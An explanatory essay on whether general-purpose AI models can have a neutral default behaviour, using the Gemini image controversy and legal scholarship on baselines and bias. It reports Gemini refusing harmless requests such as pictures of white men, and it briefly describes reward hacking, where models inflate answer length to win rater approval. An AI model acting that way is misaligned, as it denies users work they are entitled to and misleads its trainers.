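# Whether a general-purpose generative model can have a neutral or correct default behaviour, and what a standard for it would have to specify

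## How a general-purpose model comes to have a default behaviour

A general-purpose model is a generative AI model trained on a very broad range of text, images or other data, which people use for many tasks its makers did not list in advance. Researchers and lawyers also call it a foundation model. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a letter, correct a computer program, explain a tax form and discuss an election. The organisation that trains the model is its developer, and the organisation that offers it to users in a product or service is the deployer. Often one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but many firms build products on models they did not train.

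A request almost never specifies everything about its answer. People who ask what inflation is seldom say how long the explanation should be or whether it should use bullet points. A model's default behaviour is what it does on such points when neither the user nor the deployer has given an instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a default the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

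When people call a default biased, wrong or defective, they are comparing it with some other behaviour, which is called the baseline. *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* (2024), by the law professors Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein, argues that general-purpose models have no neutral baseline, so somebody has to choose a goal for them and defend it. The paper appeared soon after Google's Gemini had drawn racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Judging its claim requires knowing where a default comes from. A default results from a series of decisions by different people, most of whom made them long before the user typed anything.

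The request "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" is enough to trace those decisions. Kahn (2022) took the example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, for the *Fortune* newsletter *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*.

### Training data and the base model

The developer's staff first decide which web pages, books, computer code and other records to collect, what to discard and how to organise the rest. Training then repeats one exercise over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. In this way the model learns the statistical pattern of the collection. In their *Comments* (2026), an advocacy filing to the US Federal Trade Commission, Public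 Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that even an enormous body of text reflects only part of how people use language, because people use it in a world that the text does not contain.

A model trained on a different collection of text would describe the moon landing differently. It would be likely to give dates and crew lists if the collection held many encyclopaedias, or to use short sentences and a friendly rocket if it held many picture books. The collection's end date also affects what the model says by default. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had to give Opus 4.6 a written reminder that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the reminder for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

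This first training produces the base model, which its developer has not yet trained to act as an assistant. A base model continues text. Leike told Kahn that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, might well respond to the moon-landing request by writing more requests, such as one for an explanation of climate change to a six-year-old. That is a sensible continuation, because the request could easily appear in a list of similar ones, but it is not an answer. A base model also does not reliably stop. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), written for engineers at Meta, compares it to a search engine's autocomplete box that never finishes.

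A base model's answer depends on the text placed before the request, so it is a mistake to picture the model as the familiar assistant with its instructions removed. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format, because that format belongs to later training. To get output comparable with the assistant version's, the experiment had to use plain text and begin each prompt with an instruction to answer the question that followed. Someone has to write that opening text. If the request is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a teacher's explanation is a likely continuation of text about a kindergarten teacher kneeling among her pupils, but less likely if the text looks like a forum for people who think NASA faked the landing.

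Recent base models may also have assistant habits. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean because no one can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained partly on the outputs of other language models. If they were, their training data already reflects some developer's earlier decisions about how an assistant should sound.

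### Post-training

Post-training is the later training, often on human or AI ratings of answers, that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version, which produced the InstructGPT models. Hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Engineers call this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback.

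OpenAI disclosed whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. Labellers produced the data after a screening test on recognising and handling sensitive prompts. Researchers guided them with written instructions, comments on particular examples and informal conversation. Customers also influenced the model through the prompts they sent. The procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data of the initial training, yet labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had contributed nothing to the training data shared that preference at about the same rate, although OpenAI cautioned that this did not show agreement with any broader public.

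A developer may now have the model write about ten candidate answers, keep the one that a ranking system scores highest, and train the model on it, as PyTorch explains. For computer code, a test program can supply the reward. The choice of ranking system or test program then has much of the influence on the model's default behaviour that the choice of labellers had in 2022.

Post-training is why the model answers the moon-landing request instead of producing a list of further requests. It also determines much of the answer's style. If the labellers' instructions had favoured caution, the explanation for the child might open with a remark about checking facts with a grown-up, and if the labellers had liked jokes, it would contain more of them.

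Post-training can also shift the substance of answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared how models' and people's answers to survey questions were distributed, measuring how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Base versions of the Qwen3 models came closer to the human distribution than their post-trained counterparts at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest base model did poorly on this test, spreading its answers almost evenly over the options, but when a second method let models answer in open text, base models also came closer to the human answers.

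In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant with other characters that three openly available models can play. They recorded each model's internal activity as it answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed the directions along which the roles differed most. The default assistant lay almost at one end of the main direction, near such roles as reviewer and consultant, and nearer the middle on the others. In Gemma 2 27B, the only model whose base version they could also examine, nearly the same directions were present before post-training, though they tested the base version on text that the assistant version had written. On their reading, post-training moves a model to one region of a space of characters but only loosely keeps it there. The models stayed in that region for coding and how-to questions but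 moved away from it in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own workings, so a model's default behaviour may not last through a long conversation.

### The system prompt

The system prompt is text, normally hidden from the user, that the company running a product adds to every conversation to instruct the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the company's own apps put one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour. Customers who reach Claude through the API, which lets other firms' software call the model, do not get that text and can write their own. For example, a publisher of children's books could instruct the model to write in rhyme, and it would then describe the moon landing in rhyme.

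A small instruction about layout can have odd effects on a model's prose. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) criticises two earlier Claude models for cramming curt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets, and blames this partly on Anthropic's system prompt, which discouraged bullets.

Deleting the system prompt, the easiest layer to see and remove, does not reveal the model's own answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues use a harmless example to explain why. The data company Databricks reportedly instructed its DBRX model to answer simple questions concisely and open-ended ones thoroughly. Databricks would not have needed that instruction if training had already produced the habit. Without it, the length of an answer depends on the raters' preferences, the researchers' instructions to them and the training data.

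When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. The model had a definite behaviour in both settings, and its training determined more of that behaviour when there was no system prompt.

Developers also move choices between the system prompt and the trained model. The system prompt for Opus 4.6 contained an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed it for 4.7, and Willison presumes this was because the new model no longer had the habit of using them. If he is right, the preference is now part of the trained model and would remain even without a system prompt. Anthropic has also used the prompt to correct a trained model's behaviour. After Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got worse at some conversations about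 suicide and self-harm, it dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the claude.ai system prompt.

### Filters, sampling settings and the user's own words

A filter is a separate check that the developer or deployer can set to block or flag certain material in requests or answers. A sensible filter allows a question about the moon landing, but an over-strict one might block a question about rocket fuel. Similar safeguards can make two products out of one model. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safety measures for capabilities that people can use for good or harm. Some products also choose which model will answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that in 2025 the company used an automatic router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs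 of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user had picked.

Sampling comes in while the answer is forming. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and a program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The usual formula is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two words are in play, "rocket" with a score of 2 and "spaceship" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the program picks "rocket" about 73% of the time; at T = 0.5 it does so about 88% of the time, and at T = 2 about 62%. A low temperature gives much the same moon landing on every attempt, a high one gives more variety and more slips. The deployer normally picks the value, within whatever range the developer allows, and a user of a chat app may never learn that it exists.

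Other settings limit how much the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a limit of 128,000 output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and a deployer can set a much lower one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also have a default thinking time. OpenAI shortened it for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster replies. In the same update, OpenAI lowered another setting by mistake, which it restored in February.

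The user's words and tone come last and can override many of the earlier choices. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, a user who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting instead of the usual professional one. A request to explain the moon landing "to a six-year-old" rules out orbital mechanics, but it leaves open whether to mention the Cold War, whether to name the astronauts, and how long the answer should be.

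### When the user does not mention length

A model has to end its response somewhere, and whether it writes two sentences, writes two pages or asks the user what length they prefer, it is exhibiting a behaviour. Anthropic even gives instructions about when to ask. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt that Willison examined, Claude should normally make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, and ask first only if it can't answer the request without them.

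Every layer affects answer length. Raters who struggle to judge a complicated answer may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and a model in training can then raise its score by writing more without writing better, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. But some long answers reflect what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which sets out to remove the effect, acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers and that some explicitly ask for them. Companies then correct the result at other layers. Willison found a line in Anthropic's system prompt of September 2026 that calls for a high-level summary whenever someone wants an explanation and has not specifically requested depth. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long answers. Such corrections can have side effects. In June 2025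 OpenAI withdrew a week-old version of o4-mini that was meant to improve answer length, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

Some developers write a specification, which states how a model should behave, what others may override and who may do so. The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's specification, treats length as a guideline that users and deployers can override, even implicitly, and sets no word count. It favours longer answers when they teach the user something or deliver a finished piece of work, but it also favours brevity because padding wastes users' time and the money of customers who pay by the token. The document covers the model and leaves out much of the surrounding product. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the specification, since training can lag behind the text, teach unintended behaviour or miss unusual situations.

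If a chatbot explains the moon landing in 350 words, that length is its default behaviour, which anyone can measure by sending the request repeatedly. The specification might call for a shorter answer. A parent who finds the answer too long at bedtime is using a baseline of perhaps five sentences, and a teacher who finds it thin is comparing it with a whole lesson. The specification becomes the baseline only if someone judges the answer by it.

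## The argument that no default is neutral, and how far it goes

### The Gemini images of February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot app an image generator that could draw people. The app passed each request to a separate image model, Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures on X. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduces a request for an illustration of a German soldier of 1943. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe the results of a similar prompt, which included an Asian woman and a Black man in Nazi uniforms. Other users got Black Founding Fathers and a female pope, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), an NPR report.

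Gemini also seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men, according to the newsletter Stratechery, as cited in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. Its written answers drew complaints too. When one user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. A few days later, it answered the same question with an account of Stalin's famines, executions and labour camps.

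An instruction hidden from users probably caused the pictures. Ars Technica reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into users' requests before sending them to the image model. The evidence was indirect. Someone on X claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the procedure, and the description matched what was already known about system prompts. OpenAI had introduced the same technique in July 2022, after people noticed that DALL-E 2 usually drew chief executives as white men.

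Developers had ordinary reasons for varying the people shown in generated pictures. A chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking or what sort of person the user expects to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that will do, as Platformer pointed out. Developers were also trying to make up for training pictures that reflected the biases of the culture they came from.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He speaks of "tuning" and does not mention inserted words. He names two failures. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. As Raghavan describes Google's aim, someone who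 asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, should probably get people of several ethnicities, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. Five days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI* that Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing. Google restored images of people in August with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first for paying customers and in English, according to its *New in Gemini*.

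### The argument step by step

Pichai's word "bias" implies a comparison with something, and people who agreed that the pictures were bad did not all have the same comparison in mind. Some of Google's critics blamed the system prompt and assumed that Gemini would have been neutral without it. Grimmelmann and colleagues wrote their paper against that assumption. Their argument has roughly five steps:

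1. A charge of bias or defect needs a baseline. Negligence law has the same structure: a breach generally implies that the defendant could and should have done something else.
2. Some technologies come with a plausible candidate for that baseline, because of how engineers designed them and how people have come to rely on them.
3. A general-purpose generative model comes with no such candidate. Its possible outputs are effectively infinite, people want very different things from it, and developers' choices shape it at every stage. Leaving out an instruction is one of those choices.
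4. So nobody can find out what the model is supposed to do by inspecting it. Somebody has to choose its goals and give reasons for them.
5. A person who says that the model has failed, without saying what it was meant to achieve, has not yet made a charge that anyone else can assess.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the authors illustrate with a request for a picture of a doctor. Suppose a model with no diversity phrase in its system prompt draws almost only white men, because its developer trained it on pictures less diverse than the actual medical profession. Adding the phrase might make the model's pictures match the profession more closely, or might make them more diverse than the profession is.

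An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison matters. Suppose women make up 40% of real doctors and 10% of the doctors in the training pictures. When asked for 100 pictures of a doctor, the model draws 5 women without the phrase and 60 with it.

| Baseline | Women per 100 doctors | Model without the phrase (5 women) | Model with the phrase (60 women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual profession | 40 | 35 too few | 20 too many |
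| The training pictures | 10 | 5 too few | 50 too many |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 50 | 45 too few | 10 too many |

The phrase improves the model if the baseline is the profession or equal numbers, but makes it much worse if the baseline is the training pictures. The two sets of pictures don't settle which row to use. Critics who treat the unprompted model as the baseline have in effect added a fourth row, in which that model has zero error whatever it draws. Grimmelmann and colleagues say this move has "the advantages of theft over honest toil", a jibe they borrow from Bertrand Russell.

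### Networks, inboxes, feeds and search engines

The paper's main example of a technology that does supply a baseline is the internet's transport system. Routers pass along small packets of data, and under the principle of network neutrality they don't favour any packet because of its content or the application it belongs to. The principle matches the internet's design, which left decisions about applications to the machines at either end. A regulator can write the principle into law and catch a provider that slows down a rival's video service.

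Email and social media have similar but weaker baselines. An email service could deliver every message as it arrives, and a social network could show posts in chronological order. Spammers spoil unfiltered email and harassers spoil chronological feeds, and people then disagree about exceptions, such as whether bulk political appeals count as spam. The authors say only that neutral operation can be described for these services, so people can argue about when to depart from it. They do not say that any of the services ought to be neutral.

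Even in the network example, treating all packets alike is not neutral among applications. Wu (2003), in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*, an early and influential defence of network neutrality, warns that neutrality "depends entirely on what set of subjects you choose to be neutral among". The internet's basic protocol delivers packets as fast as it can but doesn't guarantee when they will arrive. A delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter for an email, but it does for a phone call or a live video, so equal treatment favours email over calls. Guaranteeing prompt delivery would have helped calls, but the designers left guarantees out so that the protocol could run over almost any kind of cable or radio link. They gave up some neutrality among applications to get more of it among physical connections.

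Even in the model case, network neutrality, Wu based the principle on a goal he chose and defended, not on how routers work. He thought neutrality kept competition among applications fair, which helped the best ones win. He accepted departures that served the network, such as a provider's ban on viruses.

That weakens the contrast between step 2 and step 3. The internet's design made one baseline easy to state, which is an advantage, but it did not make that baseline correct or legally binding. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) reported that in January 2025 a US appeals court overturned the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 network neutrality rules because it held that the commission had no statutory authority to make them. The court refused a rehearing in March, and in August the rules' supporters decided not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's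 *In re: MCP No. 185*.

Search engines are the closer analogy for generative models. A search engine exists to rank some pages above others, so one that treated all pages equally would be useless. There is no fact about whether a cat playing with yarn is cuter than a cat asleep in a sunbeam, but a search engine has to rank the two videos when someone searches for "cute cat video".

Grimmelmann, one of the three authors, had made this case more than a decade earlier. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), he rejected eight meanings that campaigners had given to "search neutrality". He gave some of his reasons in a 2011 post under the same title. Equal treatment of websites is incoherent, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. Relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce. Requiring an engine to return only objectively good results would take that judgment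 away from the person searching.

According to the paper, generative models have the same problem in a worse form. A search engine picks from a large but finite set of existing pages, while a model composes something new that incorporates the user's own words. A search engine also returns a list and lets the user judge which results are relevant, whereas a chatbot gives one answer with an air of authority.

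Still, the search example suggests a way forward, which the paper mentions only briefly. People who cannot agree on the correct ranking may agree that certain reasons for a ranking are illegitimate. The standard example is an engine that pushes its owner's shopping service above better results. Wu had suggested much the same for networks, by analogy with employment law. The law does not say whom an employer must hire, and employers may reject people who lack education or skill, but rejecting someone because of race needs a very special justification. A list of suspect reasons is a partial baseline that anyone can apply without first knowing what the ideal employee, search result or chatbot answer would be.

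### Baseline hell

The paper takes the phrase in its title from the legal scholar Rick Hills. In *Anti-discrimination law in Baseline Hell*, Hills (2020) discusses Andrew Koppelman's proposal to let vendors with religious objections refuse to assist at same-sex weddings if they announce the objection publicly in advance. Koppelman wanted to accommodate religion wherever doing so harms no identifiable third party. Hills replied that nobody can tell whether a baker's refusal to make a wedding cake harms the couple until they know whether the couple was entitled to service. The refusal takes something from the couple if customers have a right to shop free of discrimination, but a law that compels service takes something from the baker if bakers have a right to choose their customers, so each side can claim to be the one under attack.

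The dispute over Gemini followed this pattern. Google could say that it was correcting a bias in the training pictures, and its critics could say that it was introducing one. Both descriptions are accurate, relative to different starting points. In Hills's dispute, however, each side had a serious claim to an entitlement under a different body of law. Nobody in the Gemini dispute had a comparable claim to a particular mixture of people in a computer-generated picture.

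Hills also recommended that people stop arguing about who was harming whom and argue openly about the merits of the beliefs in question. He then did so, and concluded that racism attacks the equal standing of citizens in a way that religious disapproval of same-sex relationships need not. One may disagree with that conclusion, but he plainly thought that some answers are better than others even without an agreed baseline.

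### What follows and what does not

People can draw at least three conclusions from the argument: that no baseline comes with the technology, that no single baseline suits every use, and that no baseline is better than any other. These are easy to confuse because "there is no neutral baseline" can mean any of them. The premises support some of them much more strongly than others.

The argument that no default is neutral establishes only that the technology comes with no baseline. Removing a model's instructions and post-training does not reveal an original assistant whose behaviour could serve as the default. Wu's work makes this look less specific to AI, since routers did not come with a norm either. A general-purpose model differs in how little its design narrows the range of candidate defaults.

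The claim that no single baseline suits every use also depends on people wanting incompatible things from the same product. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that they do. Some users want a fair chatbot, while others want one that challenges them, entertains them or repeats their own opinions, and the same person may want different things on different days. A picture of one doctor also cannot show the makeup of the medical profession, even if the model is perfectly informed.

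This is good evidence against a simple rule such as "always show a range of people", but weaker evidence against a rule with conditions. Raghavan's two-sentence statement of what Google had wanted is a rule of the second kind, calling for a range of people when the request is open and an accurate depiction when it names a kind of person or a historical setting. That covers the football players, the veterinarian and the German soldier. Borderline requests are harder, because it is unclear whether, for example, a parent who wants a Viking feast for a birthday invitation is asking for something historical. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and doubted that Google's staff had been given the resources to do it in the time they had.

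The authors are more pessimistic about general-purpose chatbots. They think that assessing the chatbots' outputs on a global scale may be intractable because users want such different things. They advise policymakers to judge specific applications instead, such as a history tutor, where failure is easier to recognise. The variety of users' wishes does rule out a complete list of what makes a conversation successful, but a short list of things that are wrong in nearly all conversations is still possible. That list could reasonably include refusing to draw a white veterinarian for someone who has asked for one.

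Another response to the variety is to give up on one product for everybody. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued during the Gemini affair that the world needs a diverse set of AI assistants for the same reasons it needs a diverse press. Platformer expected chatbots to adapt to each user as they became able to remember facts about that user. Either way, there would be many baselines, and somebody would still have to choose each one.

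The premises do not support the claim that no baseline is better than any other. Roads have no natural speed limit, but 30 kilometres an hour is still a better limit outside a school than 130. Grimmelmann and colleagues do not treat all baselines as equal either. They grant that an untrained model's gibberish is useless for any purpose and that a trained model's output is at least meaningful. They say that developers must defend their goals, which would make little sense if every defence were equally good. In the doctor example they call the training pictures "biased", which they can do only because they take the actual profession as the standard.

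Another case is their discussion of Gab, a right-wing social network that released a batch of chatbots (Platformer counted 91) during the Gemini affair. Gab instructed the default one to deny the Holocaust and climate change. The authors call those instructions self-evidently non-neutral. If they are right that no default is neutral, every system prompt is non-neutral too, including the one that tells DBRX to keep simple answers short. Gab's instruction is wrong because it makes the chatbot tell people falsehoods about a genocide, which is a sound judgement based on a standard of truth.

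The soldiers of 1943 are an awkward example for an argument about missing baselines, because the pictures were wrong by nearly every likely baseline. They misrepresented the German army, were probably not what most people typing that request wanted, and were not what Google intended. The prompt did not ask for an invented scene, though a user may want one. Platformer called a set of such pictures without a single white soldier an obvious factual error, and agreeing with that does not require a theory of neutrality. Disagreement about the right default matters much more in the doctor example, for which the table gives three defensible answers.

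The argument applies even less to the refusals. A default fills in what a request leaves unspecified, and someone who types "white" has specified race. A model that refuses or changes such a request is overriding the user, and the developer cannot excuse that by saying that every default involves a choice. Grimmelmann and colleagues say that Google's diversity instruction was not different in kind from the DBRX instruction about length. That is fair for a request to draw a doctor, which leaves race unspecified, but it would be fair for the refusals only if DBRX also refused to write long answers for people who asked for them.

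### Designed instruments, degrees of neutrality and hidden instructions

Step 3 relies heavily on the fact that people make choices at every stage of a model's development, but how an instrument was made does not settle whether its results are partial. People also choose a thermometer's liquid, the width of its tube and the spacing of its marks, and nobody concludes from this that its readings are biased towards warmth. To test its accuracy, one puts it in melting ice and checks that it shows 0 °C.

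The argument that no default is neutral applies to some parts of an answer much more than to others. A thermometer has one quantity to measure, and its designer's choices all serve to track that quantity. A request for a picture of a doctor has no such quantity, and nothing like melting ice to check the result against. But if somebody asks in what year people first landed on the moon, the answer is 1969, and it is no less correct because paid raters helped to shape the model that gave it. Many requests involve both facts and choices. An explanation of last year's inflation contains a figure that anyone can check, along with a decision about which causes to mention first. The paper's "almost never" is therefore too strong for a product that people constantly ask for plain facts.

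The thermometer example does not support Google's critics. If human involvement does not prove that an output is partial, leaving out a diversity instruction does not prove that the pictures are impartial. To establish that, someone would still have to check them against some standard.

Another weakness is that the authors sometimes treat neutrality as all or nothing. They write that there is "no sense" in which a system without the diversity phrase would be more neutral than one with it. Yet they also say that the phrase may bring the model closer to the real medical profession, which would make the system with the phrase more neutral by that measure. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, likewise accept that complete political neutrality is out of reach, but they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree.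 This seems right and corrects the overstatement, but someone must still choose what to measure neutrality against. In the invented example, the system that is closer to neutral when measured against the profession is further from it when measured against the training pictures.

Some of the anger at Google concerned honesty. Gemini appears to have altered people's requests without telling them. A person who asked for the founding fathers could not see that the system had added "South Asian", and so could not object to the addition or work out why the picture looked as it did. Anyone who thinks a company should tell users when it rewrites their words can call that wrong without having a view on the correct mixture of people in a picture. A developer could accept the whole argument that no default is neutral and still owe users that disclosure. Grimmelmann and colleagues allow that people may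 object to the "non-transparent way" in which Google introduced its instruction. Platformer, which defended editing prompts, also wanted companies to be open about their models' biases and limitations.

The complaint is narrower than some of Google's critics supposed. It covers the decision to diversify pictures, which was deliberate. It does not show that Google meant to rewrite history with the images of soldiers, since by Raghavan's account the company never wanted inaccurate historical images. The complaint also applies to other companies. In 2022, OpenAI hid from users the words it added to their prompts, and in December 2023 Ars Technica noticed signs of a similar practice in Meta's image generator.

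If Gemini had printed the edited request beside each picture, users could have seen the added words and asked for their removal. That would have answered the complaint about honesty, but not the others. The pictures of the soldiers would have been just as inaccurate. A Gemini employee said during the controversy that Google would continue to show a range of people for open requests, such as one for a person walking a dog. Anyone who disliked that policy would still have had to explain which people the pictures should show instead.

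## Turning a complaint of bias or malfunction into a claim that can be checked

If no baseline comes with a general-purpose model, anyone who accuses one of bias or malfunction has to supply a baseline. A complaint that other people can check has five parts:

1. The object: the base model, product or specific use that the complaint is about, with its version and the date.
2. The behaviour: what the object does, in response to which requests, and how often.
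3. The baseline: what it should do instead.
4. The tolerance: how far, and how often, it may depart from the baseline before the departure counts as a breach.
5. The entitlement: why the complainant, or the person harmed, has a right to that baseline.

Suppose a hospital group pays for leaflet software with a built-in image generator. A manager tells the supplier that on 3 March the generator received the prompt "a doctor" 100 times, with no other instruction, and drew women in 12 of the pictures. Women make up 40% of the group's doctors, and the contract requires pictures of staff to match the group's workforce to within 10 percentage points. The supplier may dispute any of these claims, but the complaint is specific enough for it to know what they are.

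If the manager had not named the object, the supplier might have tested the underlying model without the leaflet software's system prompt, got 30 women, and reported that it could not reproduce the fault. Both results would be correct, but for different systems. A complaint that the software "keeps drawing men" leaves out the behaviour, so the supplier cannot tell whether to test doctors, surgeons or people in general. Without a baseline, neither side can tell whether 12 women is too few. If the contract set no tolerance, the manager could call 39 women a breach and the supplier could call 25 close enough.

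Complainants most easily forget to state their entitlement, the reason the system should behave as they expect. The supplier could accept every number and still ask why its pictures should match this hospital group's staff. Here the reason is the contract. In other cases it might be a statute, an instruction the user gave, or a public promise. Grimmelmann and colleagues think, for example, that a company that promises to "organize the world's information" should design its system accordingly. A moral reason is also enough, since a person can object to a chatbot that denies the Holocaust without having a contract. But the complainant has to state the reason, because measurement cannot provide it.

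### Four things people mean by bias

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard. The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They cite US labour statistics in which women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the sex ratio of the general population. The percentages alone do not show whether either deviation is morally wrong, which depends on a moral standard and on how the deviation arose. Danks and London call the bare accusation that an algorithm is biased "uninformative" because it leaves out the size of the deviation, the norm, and whether departing from that norm is objectionable.

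Danks and London's neutral sense of bias covers at least four complaints that people often treat as one. The hospital manager's complaint is that a share of pictures does not match a statistical target. Designers can be right to miss such a target deliberately. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that will allocate healthcare and so help shape the future population. Its designers might train it on data that misrepresent the present, so that it does not preserve an unjust pattern.

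A complaint of unequal treatment can be checked without a target number. The tester changes one feature of a request, such as the name of the person it mentions, and compares the two results, so the treatment of one group serves as the baseline for the other. Researchers have done this with programs that score the emotion in a sentence, and found different scores for sentences containing names associated with African Americans and with European Americans. Somebody still has to decide which features should make no difference, because some unequal treatment is appropriate, as when a chatbot explains the moon landing differently to a child and to an engineer. A generator can also pass this test and miss a statistical target, for instance if 12 in every 100 people it draws are women, whoever the user is.

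Partiality is a leaning that exists before anyone looks at the case in hand. When people complain that a chatbot favours one political party, they usually mean this. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from a dictionary definition of this kind and turns it into a formula:

B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o)).

Here a is the input, o is an output, P(o | a) is the probability distribution of outputs for that input, and P(o) is the distribution when the input is ignored. D measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. A system that ignores its input therefore has infinite bias.

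Suppose one generator draws men in 88% of its pictures of people, whatever the request, and another draws men half the time overall but 88% of the time for doctors. For the request "a doctor", D is zero for the first generator and about 0.33 for the second, so their bias scores are infinite and about 3. The second generator therefore counts as much less biased, even though it associates doctors with men, because its output changes with the word "doctor".

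Resnik offers this only as a first attempt and accepts that bias in this sense is often harmless. For harmful bias, he proposes comparing a system's outputs with those it would give without access to information it ought not to use, such as a person's membership of a protected group. The printed formula again takes the inverse of the difference, so a system that ignored the forbidden information completely would get the worst score. He seems to intend the difference itself.

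Unlawful discrimination is narrower, because it includes only conduct that a law covers. The legal standard can also conflict with statistical accuracy. Danks and London describe cases in which a legally protected characteristic helps to predict an outcome. A system that uses the characteristic violates the legal standard, and one that ignores it makes less accurate predictions, so in these cases no system is unbiased by both standards. A complainant who relies on a statute can point to an entitlement it already sets out, but must show that the statute applies. For example, a law against refusing to hire women as doctors does not obviously cover a generated picture of a doctor.

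### Unstated norms in research on bias

Researchers have often left these distinctions out too. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software, all those they knew of on written text up to May 2020. They found that 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none, and 32% had no apparent moral motivation, often focusing on the software's performance instead. Researchers working on the same task often used "bias" to mean different things.

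They classed the motivation of 23 papers as vague or unstated, but found no paper whose measuring technique was vague or unstated. In those 23 papers, researchers had measured something definite without clearly explaining what was wrong with it. In other papers, the measurement did not fit the stated worry. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of things such as jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

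In their survey of papers on bias, Blodgett and colleagues recommend that anyone who alleges bias should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. That covers the behaviour and much of the entitlement. It is easy to leave out who is harmed. Some of the papers on "racial bias" concerned what a text expressed about a group, while others concerned software that marked down text written by members of that group. These problems harm different people and need different tests. The labels used as correct answers can also introduce a norm. In one experiment described in the survey, people judging tweets were less likely to label African-American English offensive if the researchers had first told them about dialect differences. The two sets of labels would give software trained or tested on them different baselines.

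The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages can't be taken to describe current research. But its criticism applies to any score reported without an explanation of why it matters.

### Resnik's argument that bias is built in

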